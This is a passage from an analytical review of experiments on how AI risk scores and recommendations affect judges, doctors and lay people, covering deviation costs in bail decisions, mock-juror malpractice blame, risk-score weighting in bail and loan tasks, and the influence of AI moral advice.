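If deviation costs distort decisions, designers can make the system recommend caution less often. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, under certain assumptions and for small deviation costs, the best cut-off for recommending caution rises with the deviation cost. The best recommendation can therefore differ from the action the system would take if it were deciding alone.

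A simple example illustrates this. The person and the system each receive their own random number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two add up to at least 1. Without a deviation cost, the system should recommend caution when its number is above 0.5. With the bail costs of 1 and 3, the average cost of mistakes is 0.375 when the person decides alone and 0.188 when the system gives recommendations. Adding a deviation cost (D) of 2 raises the average only to 0.191 and moves the best cut-off to about 0.51. In this example, the deviation cost makes results only slightly worse, and changing the cut-off offsets very little of that increase.

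But the person and the system in this example have equally useful information. McLaughlin and Spiess show that recommendations can be worse than none when D is large and the person has much better information than the system. To avoid blame, people follow the poorly informed recommendation instead of acting on what they know.

A bigger change would be to have the system give no recommendation when it is unsure. The judge then has nothing to deviate from, so D disappears. If the system gave no recommendation about the sole carer, and the judge still arrived at 40%, the threshold would return to 0.5 and the judge would release the defendant.

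Removing the word "detain" may not be enough, because people can read a high score as a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore also consider withholding scores in the middle of the range. A person who faces no penalty for deviating from a recommendation would decide worse without those scores, so withholding them makes sense only where that penalty, D, is substantial. For systems that already show a score, their model implies that an explicit recommendation based on it adds no information and can only distort the decision.

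Having the system stay silent in borderline cases does less to protect the considerations it omits, because it identifies those cases using its own estimate. Suppose the defendant is a parent, the risk is 60%, and detention would do the child a harm of 2. Release costs 1.8 and detention costs 2.4, so the judge should release the defendant. But a system with a threshold of 25% would not classify a 60% risk as borderline and would recommend detention. With a D of 2, the judge's cost of release rises to 3.0, which is more than the cost of detention, so the judge detains the defendant.

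Supporters of deference could also welcome deviation costs. McLaughlin and Spiess concede that if the decision-maker weighs the two mistakes differently from the institution, a deviation cost may improve decisions by pulling them towards the institution's policy. A court that worries about erratic judges might want such a cost. But this is a poor defence of detaining the sole carer if the court, like APPR, wants its judges to consider family life.

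### Mock jurors and doctors who reject AI advice

McLaughlin and Spiess assume a deviation cost, D, but do not measure it. The most direct evidence for it comes from mock malpractice cases, in which members of the public judge a doctor whose patient was harmed. These cases fit the model well because D applies only after something has gone wrong.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) analysed answers from 1,356 of about 2,000 American adults recruited in March 2020. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor had consulted an AI system about her chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have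 made the same decision.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, while American courts leave the verdict to lay jurors.

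A doctor who rejects the advice also gives a different dose, which makes a simple comparison of accepting and rejecting hard to interpret. The effect of the AI is easier to see if the dose stays the same, as in this arrangement of the average ratings:

| Study and participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Larger dose, AI agreed | Larger dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
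| Tobia and colleagues, American adults | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| Tacconelli and colleagues, American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| Tacconelli and colleagues, German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| Tacconelli and colleagues, German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, doctors scored 1.22 points lower when they went against the AI, with either dose. This surprised legal scholars, some of whom had warned that following unusual AI advice would be legally risky for doctors. A doctor who accepted the AI's advice to give the larger dose scored a little higher than one who rejected it and gave the standard dose.

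In the newer American sample, the same penalty was only 0.42 points, about a third as large. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the overall pattern was the same. Participants again preferred doctors who accepted standard advice to doctors who rejected it. They rated accepting and rejecting unusual advice about equally, because the penalties for unusual treatment and for defying the AI roughly cancelled out. But the smaller penalty matters for the model, since a small D changes few decisions. The drop might reflect changing attitudes to AI or differences between the samples. Even the lowest American rating in the newer study, 4.74, is on the reasonable side of the scale.

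These results give little support to the idea that the penalty falls mainly on people who reject cautious advice. If the standard dose counts as the cautious option, Americans penalised a doctor equally for rejecting cautious advice and for rejecting less cautious advice. German physicians penalised a doctor more for giving the larger dose against advice (0.76 points) than for giving the standard dose against advice (0.24 points), but the sample was too small to establish that the two penalties differed. Among German adults, the penalty was 0.07 points for the larger dose, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.30 points for the standard dose.

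Radiology fits the model more closely, because a radiologist who dismisses a correct alarm has taken a risk against cautious advice. Michael Bernstein and colleagues described lawsuits over a missed brain bleed and a missed chest abnormality to more than 1,300 people and asked whether the radiologist was liable. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), just over 56% held the radiologist liable in the brain case when the description didn't mention AI, compared with half when an AI system had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

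Part of that large increase may have nothing to do with disobeying a machine. If software could find the bleed, the bleed was probably visible, and a careful radiologist should perhaps have seen it. A juror who reasons this way is using the AI's result as evidence of carelessness. That may be fair, whereas blaming a radiologist simply for disobeying a machine is not, so the distinction matters to a court. The radiologist has the same reason to fear disagreeing with the system in either case.

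Information about the AI's mistakes also affected the verdicts. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein thinks people tend to imagine AI as almost infallible, and that they sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes errors.

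A smaller follow-up suggests that blame also depends on when the radiologist sees the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old emergency patient. The AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a drug that makes bleeding worse. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault after the single reading and 53% after the double reading.

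The second figure is close to the 56% who blamed a radiologist working without AI in the earlier experiment. Penn State notes that both experiments used the same hypothetical case, but the participants were different, so the comparison is rough. A second reading may remove much of the added blame for departing from the system's recommendation, without changing the recommendation itself. It also fits Kempt and Nagel's proposal that a system should respond only after the doctor has made a diagnosis. However, reading every scan twice takes time, and hospitals often buy AI to save time.

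These participants were mock jurors who didn't hear expert witnesses argue about the AI or deliberate with other jurors, and most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. However, the model depends on what doctors expect to happen. A doctor who hears that three-quarters of mock jurors blamed a radiologist for dismissing an alarm may become more cautious, whether or not real juries would agree.

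The evidence about judges is weaker. Survey experiments with representative American samples described a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who later killed a pedestrian. People blamed the judge slightly more when an algorithm had given advice, but about equally whether the judge had followed or rejected it. A later sample showed no reliable difference between a judge who had advice and one who had none. This suggests that, in the bail case, D could be close to zero for the general public. But a judge may fear a particular reporter or political opponent more than they fear the average survey respondent.

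### Punishment after selfish and generous advice

A malpractice case involves a mistake about facts, whereas Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, used real money to study how people punish selfish choices. Decision-makers could keep 100 points and give a charity nothing, or keep 60 and give the charity 40. Some first read advice, from a person or from the language model GPT-4, encouraging one of these choices. A representative sample of 633 Americans then decided whether to punish them. These evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own points on each decision, and every point they spent took 3 from the decision-maker.

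Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points to punish a selfish choice made without advice. They spent 6.12 when the decision-maker had ignored generous advice, and 4.34 when the decision-maker had followed selfish advice. Whether the advice came from a person or from GPT-4 made no detectable difference. These results support the idea that ignoring a recommendation increases blame, but suggest that people would react in much the same way if the adviser were human. Replacing a risk score with a probation officer's opinion might therefore not change how much extra blame a judge expects for going against the advice.

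The generous choices are more relevant to ethical overrides, because people who gave to the charity after GPT-4 had told them to be selfish had rejected a machine's advice for a good reason. Evaluators spent 2.21 points on punishing them, compared with 1.92 for generous people who had received no advice. So the evaluators gave them no credit for resisting, but the difference is tiny. When people can see that someone defied advice to help others, the extra punishment for defying it seems to be small.

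A judge who releases the sole carer can't count on such a mild reaction. The charity's gain in the experiment was certain and visible to everyone, but the benefit to the child is hard to observe. A crime by the defendant would be public and have an identifiable victim.

Leib and colleagues also asked evaluators to divide responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's). After selfish choices, the average was about 36 when the decision-maker had followed advice from GPT-4, 38 when they had followed advice from a person, and about 16 when they had ignored generous advice. Following a machine's advice therefore moved some responsibility away from the decision-maker, but most of it stayed with them.

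### Recommendations to withdraw life support

Following a machine can also make a decision look worse. In *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues asked people about a patient who had spent years in a coma after a traffic accident and would probably never regain consciousness. In two of their experiments, with 285 Finnish speakers and 401 English speakers, either a senior physician or an AI recommended switching off life support, and a junior physician or a robot doctor then switched it off. Participants approved of the decision most when both were human, and less when an AI made the recommendation, even if a human physician made the final decision.

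A larger experiment with 1,154 participants tested every combination of human and machine recommenders and decision-makers, and also asked about keeping life support on. Approval of switching it off was about 0.6 points lower on a 7-point scale when machines filled both roles than when humans did. Approval of keeping it on was about the same whoever made the recommendation or the decision. Further experiments suggested that doubts about the AI's competence and its ability to explain itself account for part of the gap. Laakasuo and colleagues describe all of this work as exploratory because the results did not consistently support their original hypotheses.

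These results seem to conflict with the mock-juror studies, in which a doctor who agreed with the AI was usually safer from blame. But the jurors judged a doctor after a treatment had gone wrong, whereas participants in the life-support study rated the morality of a decision in which nobody had made an obvious mistake. People may accept that a reasonable doctor would follow an AI's advice about a dose and still dislike an AI's involvement in a decision to let someone die.

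A doctor who expects the public to react this way won't see an AI's recommendation to withdraw life support as protection from blame, and may hesitate because of it. The doctor might keep treating the patient despite believing the recommendation is right, which is the opposite of the over-compliance that McLaughlin and Spiess predict.

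## Experiments on risk scores and competing values

Green and Chen designed their 2021 experiment to find out whether people give a risk more weight after seeing a score, even when nobody will blame them for the outcome. Supporters of risk scores generally assume that a score improves people's estimates of risk without changing how they weigh that risk against other concerns.

### Why a changed decision is hard to interpret

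Suppose a judge detains anyone whose risk is above 35% and thinks a certain defendant's risk is 30%. The judge would release this defendant without a risk score, but detains them after seeing one. The judge may now think the risk is 40% because of the score. Or the judge may still think it is 30% but tolerate less risk after seeing it expressed as a number, so that the threshold has dropped to 25%. Both changes lead to the same decision. The score served its purpose if it made the judge's estimate more accurate, but if it lowered the threshold, it made the court's policy stricter without anyone choosing that.

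The two changes can also cancel out. If a score lowers the judge's estimate from 40% to 25% and the threshold from 35% to 20%, the judge jails the defendant either way, and a researcher who compares decisions will conclude that the score had no effect.

To tell these apart, a researcher needs to know what risk the decision-makers perceived. But asking them would make them all think about risk, even those who had not seen a score. That would spoil the comparison, so Green and Chen asked other people instead.

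### The bail and loan experiment

In May 2020 they recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed the answers of the 2,140 who passed their checks. Of these, 1,040 worked on bail cases and 1,100 on applications for government home-improvement loans. The loans involve a similar conflict of aims, because the government wants its money back but also wants to help low-income people who cannot get affordable loans from banks. The instructions explained the competing aims in each setting.

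About half the participants in each setting saw a risk score. In both halves, roughly three-quarters of participants made decisions and the rest estimated risks. The cases came from the records of 300 real felony defendants and 300 real borrowers. The score was a predicted risk, shown as a percentage rounded to the nearest ten, with no recommended action.

For each defendant, Green and Chen averaged the risk estimates of people who had seen the score and, separately, of people who had not. They used these averages as the risk that the decision-makers in each group perceived. They could then compare how often participants detained defendants rated at 30% without the score and defendants rated at 30% with it. If the score changes only risk estimates, the two detention rates should match.

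They fitted a curve to the decisions in each group. With *r* as the average estimate in tens of percentage points (so 30% is 3), the log-odds of detention, meaning the logarithm of the chance of detention divided by the chance of release, were

−2.74 + 0.60*r* without the score, and −3.88 + 0.87*r* with it.

For rejecting a loan they were

−4.15 + 0.60*r* without the score, and −3.41 + 0.65*r* with it.

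Turning these back into percentages gives approximately the following rates:

| Average estimate of risk | Detained, no score | Detained, score shown | Loan rejected, no score | Loan rejected, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| 40% | 42% | 40% | 15% | 31% |
| 60% | 70% | 79% | 37% | 62% |

In the bail cases, the score made participants more sensitive to differences in risk. They detained fewer people whose risk they estimated at below about 42% and more people whose risk they estimated at above that. In the loan cases, participants who saw the score were more averse to risk at every level, and at most levels they were about twice as likely to reject an applicant. They rarely estimated an applicant's risk at 60% or higher, so the last row matters less for loans.

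Participants don't seem to have noticed the change. Those who saw a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who did not. Blame is an unlikely explanation, since participants earned a flat $3 and did not have to answer to anyone for the results. Green and Chen do not know why the two settings differed. They suggest that people already think about risk when they consider bail, so a score strengthens the habit, whereas in loan cases it raises a concern that was less prominent before.

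### What the 1.9% and 8.3% measure

Green and Chen state in their summary that the score increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9% and reduced government aid by 8.3%. These figures are percentage-point differences between two simulated conditions, in which they used their fitted models to simulate decisions on more than 4,000 defendants and loan applicants. In one condition, the score changed both people's estimates of risk and how they weighed that risk, as it seemed to do in the experiment, while in the other it changed only their estimates.

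For loans, the simulated rejection rate was 22.2% with no score. If the score had changed only people's estimates of risk, the rate would have fallen to 14.9%, because the score led people to see most applicants as safer than they had thought. With the change in weighing included, the rate was 23.2%, only one point higher than with no score. The 8.3-point difference between 14.9% and 23.2% measures the aid that better estimates should have produced but didn't, as a share of applications rather than dollars.

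In the bail simulation, the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants was 5.6 points if only estimates changed and 7.5 points, about a third more, if the weighing changed too. The gap grew because the change in weighing reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants but only 3.0 points for Black defendants. Participants rated Black defendants as riskier on average, so fewer Black defendants benefited from the greater leniency at low risk.

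People who mainly want fewer people in jail could welcome the bail result, as could those who think detention should track risk more closely. Green and Chen object that a court's balance between risk and liberty is a matter of public policy, and that here it changed as a side effect of installing software. Their objection holds even for people who like the new balance, because the next score might shift it the other way, as the loan cases suggest.

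Despite the precise figures, the evidence that people changed how they weighed risk is indirect, because nobody measured the decision-makers' own risk estimates. The people who estimated loan risks had to give a percentage and earned a bonus for accuracy, so they had reason to use the percentage they were shown. Those who made decisions had less reason to study it. If they paid it less attention, their own estimates would have fallen less than the average estimates did, and they would look more risk-averse than they were. They did not ignore the score completely, because applicants whose estimated risk fell most also tended to do better in the decisions.

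The bail result may also have arisen because the score made people's risk estimates more alike. Suppose everyone detains above 50%, and the average estimate for a defendant is 40%. Without a score, estimates vary widely, and the few people who put the risk above 50% will detain. With a score, estimates may cluster around 40%, so almost nobody detains. If the average is 60%, the same clustering leads almost everyone to detain. The curve gets steeper even though nobody's threshold has moved. Green and Chen say their data rule out a related explanation, that the score only made people more confident in their estimates.

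In the experiment, the score lowered participants' average estimate of loan risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and made their estimates more accurate, yet they rejected about as many applicants with the score (23.1%) as without it (22.1%). Whichever explanation is right, an agency that bought the score expecting better estimates to lead to more loans would have been disappointed.

Risk scores can also affect people's estimates of risk unevenly by race. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 participants only to predict defendants' risk. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, its upward influence on their predictions was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants than for white defendants. A racial gap in decisions can therefore begin in the risk estimates, before anyone weighs risk against liberty.

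### The same score for a poorer and a richer defendant

*Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020) reports an experiment with 340 real judges. Each judge read one of four versions of a case and chose a sentence of probation, jail or prison. The versions differed only in whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether risk assessment information was included. That information made judges less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one.

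The paper's explanation is that poverty can count for or against an offender. A judge thinking about blame may see a hard life as a reason for mercy, while one thinking about the future may see it as a sign that the person will offend again. Risk information may have shifted the judges' attention from blame to the future, making poverty a reason for incarceration rather than leniency. The sole carer's child can also count either way.

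If this explanation is right, the judges used the same fact for a different purpose, which is a larger change than giving risk slightly more weight. The experiment can't confirm this because, as Green and Chen point out, it recorded the judges' sentences but not their estimates of risk, so the judges may have revised their view of how dangerous each defendant was. The researchers did not predict the reversal, and had tentatively expected the defendant's wealth to matter in the same way with and without the score. The result also rests on variations of a single case, with roughly 85 judges reading each version. A result from judges deserves more attention than one from online workers, but another experiment should repeat this one before a court relies on it.

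### Overriding a system that seems biased

In these experiments, the score may have weakened people's other concerns. An explanation of how a system works can instead strengthen those concerns by giving people a moral reason to distrust the system. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested whether people who distrust a system for this reason override it in the right cases.

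In one experiment, 600 lay participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, a task that resembles searching for job candidates online. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, eight right and six wrong. All six mistakes followed a gender stereotype: the AI labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors. One group saw no explanation for the recommendations. Another saw highlighted words related to the work, such as "research", and a third saw highlighted words related to gender, such as "she" or "husband". The two kinds of highlighting came from two real models that had learned from different vocabularies but gave the same recommendations for all 14 people.

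Participants who saw the gendered words rated the system much less fair than those who saw work-related words did (2.54 versus 3.53 out of 5). They also overrode it more often, by 4.5 percentage points according to Gallaga's University of Texas summary, *When Should Humans Override AI?* The additional overrides were no more accurate. Final decisions were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with work-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, differences small enough to be due to chance.

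The suspicion was reasonable, since a system that uses "she" to decide whether someone is a professor is likely to make mistakes about women, and this one did. But participants could not tell from the highlighting which women it had mislabelled. The system labelled six women as teachers, and three of them were. Someone who overrode all six recommendations would correct three mistakes and make three new ones. To do better, participants had to find evidence in each biography, and the highlighting did not help them find it. With a more accurate system, overriding every suspicious recommendation would introduce more mistakes than it corrected.

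The work-related words made the system look fair, although they didn't change its recommendations, which followed the same stereotypes. Participants who saw those words corrected fewer of the system's mistakes about men than participants who saw no explanation.

But there are reasons besides accuracy to override a biased system, and the gendered explanations did narrow the gap between error rates for women and men. Without explanations, participants wrongly labelled 41.3% of the women professors as teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men. The gendered explanations cut that gap from 19.3 points to 9.7, partly by reducing mistakes about women and partly by increasing mistakes about men. An employer concerned that women lose out on senior jobs might accept this trade, but it isn't the same as people catching the machine's errors, which is the usual aim of laws that require human oversight.

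In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white, to grant or deny parole. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of how racially biased the AI supposedly was. Overall accuracy stayed near 60% in all three conditions. The average difference between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates was 26.6 points when participants decided alone, 16.7 with the recommendation, and 11.1 with both the recommendation and the chart.

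But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts, and smaller samples produce larger differences by chance. An unbiased participant with a 60% chance of getting any case right would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues observed a similar pattern. They report that a simulation before the study found no significant problem with the unequal numbers of decisions, but this calculation suggests that the unequal numbers could account for the whole improvement. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers would show whether they do.

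### From online workers to professionals

Experiments with lay people can show that an effect is possible. Green and Chen randomly assigned who saw the score, so they can attribute differences between the groups to it, even before any court has used the software on real defendants. They argue that judges and financial professionals are subject to many of the same biases as everyone else. They also accept that professional identity and specialised knowledge could change the result, so the figures of 1.9 and 8.3 points can't be assumed to hold in a real court or loan office.

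Professionals have more experience than online workers, but they face messier cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that laboratory participants usually receive a short list of relevant facts, whereas judges must also deal with police reports and victims' statements. A score might matter less alongside so much other material, or more if it seems to make the material easier to assess. In their review, scores used in practice have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

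The mix of cases can also affect results. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges whose response to one prediction depends on the others they have seen. In the model, a judge with limited capacity to act on high-risk cases follows high-risk predictions less often when they are common, and a judge with little trust in the system follows it less after seeing more of its errors. In the biography experiment, researchers chose cases so that the AI would be wrong in 6 of 14, and people might override a system less readily if it were seldom wrong.

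*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with child protection workers, found a more hopeful result among professionals. Giving workers an algorithmic tool reduced harm to children. The paper attributes this to more accurate risk assessments, perhaps because workers spent less time searching for data and more time thinking. Supporters of risk scores promise this kind of improvement. But the paper's model explains the results through accuracy alone. The paper does not separately test whether the tool changed how much risk workers thought justified intruding on a family, which was Green and Chen's question.

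The bail experiment also told participants nothing about defendants' children or work, the kind of fact that makes the sole carer's case difficult. Its profiles gave a defendant's age, race, gender, alleged offence and criminal history, including any missed court dates. Participants could weigh risk against the general harm of jail, but not against a particular defendant's circumstances. A closer test would show judges the same defendant with and without a dependent child, and with and without a score, while other judges estimated the risk in each version. If the child affected decisions less when a score was shown, but the risk estimates stayed the same, the likely cause would be a change in how judges weighed the child against the risk.

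## Experiments in which a machine gives moral advice

A risk score can change both how large people think a risk is and how much weight they give it. A moral dilemma that states the outcome of each option rules out the first effect, because advice about it adds no facts. If people change their answers after advice, they are either weighing the same consequences differently or simply doing what the adviser suggested.

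### Cadets with a robot adviser

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) reports a field study of 62 US military cadets with an average age of 19. For three months, as part of a course in military strategy, they worked in a simulated command centre with an adviser who helped them gather intelligence and check targets. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

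The cadets then read about a war in which they had to divide losses between soldiers and civilians. A five-point scale ran from sacrificing all the soldiers (1) to sacrificing all the civilians (5), with compromises in between. Each option came with approximate death tolls, so no facts were in doubt, unlike in experiments on identifying targets or approving strikes. The option with the fewest total deaths was the worst for civilians. Cadets answered once on their own, again after their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and a third time after the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths.

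After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets (48%) changed their answer, nearly all of them towards sacrificing more civilians. The share was 49% with the robot and 48% with the human adviser. After the opposite recommendation, 28 of those 30 (93%) changed their answer again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original answer.

The paper's own figures cast doubt on its description of the other 14 as having integrated the new advice into a lasting change. Of the 20 cadets in the whole sample who ended at a new position, 19 were more protective of civilians than at the start. So at least 13 of the 14 had moved past their starting point in the direction of the second recommendation. The advice to minimise total deaths had almost no lasting effect. The effect of the second recommendation may not have lasted either, since cadets gave their final answer right after reading it.

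The experiment had no control group of cadets who answered again without advice, and all the cadets received the two recommendations in the same order. Some people change their minds when they hear a question twice, or assume that the researcher wants a different answer. But random second thoughts would go in both directions, and all 34 changes after the second recommendation followed it. The advice therefore probably had some effect, though 48% may overstate it. Because the order never varied, the cadets may have found the case for protecting civilians more convincing or followed whichever advice came last.

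The similarity between the robot and the human adviser is also less informative than it looks. With only 21 cadets in one group, the study could easily have missed a true gap of 20 percentage points. Both advisers gave their recommendations as text, and one cadet could not remember who the human adviser was. No cadets received the same advice from a stranger, so the study can't show what three months of working together added.

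Some cadets moved only part of the way. One chose the "next best option" because killing only civilians "would make me a monster". Several in the robot group wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. Statements about simply following the adviser never made up more than 8% of the explanations. The paper presents this as evidence against unthinking obedience, but the evidence is weak because people often don't know what has influenced them.

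### Advice to follow a rule and advice to save more lives

Wolff's dissertation at the University of Regensburg, *What Should (A)I Do?* (2026), included people who received no advice. In the first of its four experiments, 1,168 people, mostly students, worked through nine dilemmas with two options each. Those who received advice also read a short argument for it. ChatGPT wrote the advice, but Wolff told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human moral expert. The advice favoured, at random, either the utilitarian option (the one with the best overall outcome) or the option that respected a moral rule, such as the rule against killing.

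Rule-based advice raised the odds of a rule-based choice by 75% when participants thought it came from an AI and by 78% when they thought it came from a person. In Wolff's model, either increase raises a typical participant's chance of choosing the rule-based option from about 42% to about 56%. Utilitarian advice had no detectable effect, regardless of its apparent source.

Overall, participants made the recommended choice about 55% of the time. The advice's influence was modest, since its direction was random and people who ignored it would still have matched it about half the time. Two of the eight dilemmas in the final analysis were practical choices with no obvious rule-based answer, such as whether to take a train or a bus.

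Wolff suggests that arguing for harming someone draws attention to the harm, which provokes resistance. Utilitarian advice was persuasive in earlier experiments that gave little argument for it. The first recommendation the cadets received was a direct call to minimise deaths, so if Wolff is right, it should have met less resistance.

The two studies also measured change differently, which probably matters. A cadet who went from 2 to 3 on the scale, accepting somewhat more civilian deaths, counted as having shifted. Wolff's participants had only two options, so they had to switch from one to the other to count. Cadets also answered the same question again right after reading the advice, which makes it more obvious that a change might be welcome. Future officers may be more used to comparing casualty figures than students are, although neither study tested this.

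Wolff's fourth experiment is closer to the cadets' task, because participants made a decision, received advice and decided again. Their decisions were much less stable when the advice opposed their first choice. In life-and-death dilemmas, this was especially true of people who had first chosen the utilitarian option. The cadets' return to protecting civilians fits that pattern. The studies do conflict over whether utilitarian advice can change people's decisions, and on that question Wolff's first experiment deserves more weight because it had a comparison group.

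### Do the reasons matter?

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) compared a machine's influence with social pressure. They adapted psychologist Solomon Asch's classic experiment, in which people go along with a group that gives wrong answers. The 165 participants rated how acceptable an action was in each of 18 dilemmas, such as pushing one person in front of a runaway railcar to save five.

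One group joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answers. Two other groups heard a synthetic voice that they believed belonged to an AI, though it was a recording. One of these groups heard only an answer, and the other also heard a sentence or two of moral reasoning. In 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answer went against common moral opinion. Participants answered aloud and filled in a private form.

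| Source of the answers | Average distance from the reference answer (lower means more conformity) | Spoken answers that differed from private ones |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 1.12 | 56% |
| AI with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| AI without reasons | 1.56 | 0.8% |

The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the group did, and the AI that gave answers without reasons influenced them less. These scores do not include a comparison with people who heard no answers, so they do not show whether the second AI's answers had any effect.

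Venerina and colleagues' description of the scores is also a problem. They write that the reference answers came from the control group, whose views the scripted answers were meant to contradict. Taken literally, this would mean that a low score indicates resistance. They probably mean that they wrote the script by reversing the control group's answers. The interviews support that reading, since participants who heard reasons often described the AI as a guide, while those who heard answers alone tended to dismiss it as poorly trained.

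More than half of the spoken answers in the human group differed from what the same people wrote in private, so much of their agreement was only public. Participants in the AI groups nearly always wrote what they had said. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasons had changed people's minds. But spoken and written answers matched most closely in the group that the AI influenced least, whose members had no reason to pretend. One of them asked what an AI could do to them, and added, "A crowd might judge me." A judge or doctor who overrides an AI's recommendation may face disapproval from other people.

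Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that giving good reasons for an AI's moral advice made no difference to how people responded to it. They used everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone who has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 should keep the promise after learning it would sell for $300 online. In their third experiment, 663 British participants said what the person in the dilemma should do, used an AI adviser for a while, and then answered again after it recommended the selfish option. Some participants read sensible reasons for the recommendation, others a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and others absurd reasons, including the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated.

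The recommendation was about as persuasive with no reasons as with sensible ones. Without reasons, it moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness on a 100-point scale. With absurd reasons, it moved them about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the recommendation itself unless something in the message warns them not to.

Two differences between the experiments might explain the conflict. Landes and colleagues made their messages equally long, so even the one without reasons looked like a considered response. In the other experiment, the AI that gave no reasons stated only its answer. Reasons may have helped there because they made the AI seem thoughtful, whatever the quality of the argument. The stakes in that experiment were also much higher, and people may want a justification before they approve of a death. However, Landes and colleagues cite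 a separate experiment by Krügel and colleagues that used a life-and-death dilemma and also found that a short justification made no difference.

People who follow a recommendation just as readily when it comes without reasons lack the moral understanding that Alison Hills values. David Enoch's defence of deference depends on the adviser being reliable, and the second experiment by Landes and colleagues tested whether people pay attention to reliability. Some of the 490 participants first saw the AI give useful advice on other problems. The rest saw it give nonsense, such as recommending interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. Participants rated the AI that gave nonsense far worse, but its later advice on a moral dilemma influenced them just as much.

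### How people can distrust an adviser and still follow it

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants in total. In the first two, people in the United Kingdom gave their own view of a dilemma and then read advice from a human expert or an AI. One dilemma was whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers would not find a group of people in hiding. Given the same advice, participants trusted the AI less than the human, were less willing to rely on it in future, and said they would blame someone more for following it. Even when they agreed with the AI, they expected to agree with it less often in future than with a human adviser.

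Participants also tended to distrust advisers who recommended harming one person as a means of saving others. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, a short summary of the research, emphasises distrust of utilitarian AI in particular. But the second study suggests that, after allowing for whether participants agreed with the advice, human advisers lost more trust than machines did for giving it, perhaps because people already expected machines to be utilitarian.

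These results are compatible with the experiments in which AI advice changed people's answers. Myers and Everett asked for participants' own judgements only before the advice, so they measured trust but not influence. Landes and colleagues measured both in their first experiment, in which 189 people read identical advice attributed to either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a doctorate. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, by 57.6 to 51.1 on a 100-point scale, but the advice influenced them equally whichever source it was attributed to.

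Part of the explanation may be that the distrust was mild. A rating of 51 is in the middle of the scale, and people can trust a machine less than a philosopher and still take its advice seriously. But mild distrust can't explain why the AI that had recommended interpretive dance was just as influential as the useful one, since its ratings were terrible. Those ratings recovered a great deal after it gave one sensible-looking piece of moral advice. People seem to consider an adviser's character and record when they rate it, but mostly react to the message in front of them when they answer a dilemma. So if a survey shows that a hospital's doctors distrust a system, the hospital can't conclude that the system's recommendations don't affect their decisions.

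Shared values appear to affect trust more than whether the adviser is human. In both of the studies described above, participants' agreement with the advice predicted their trust much more strongly than the type of adviser did. This makes it harder to use a machine to correct people's moral mistakes, because people will trust it most when its advice matches what they already think. Similarity may affect decisions as well as trust. In Wolff's third experiment, participants received advice from a human and an AI at the same time. Those who saw the human adviser as similar to themselves were more likely to follow the human, and those who found the AI's advice helpful were more likely to follow the AI. When the two advisers disagreed, participants had no general preference for either.

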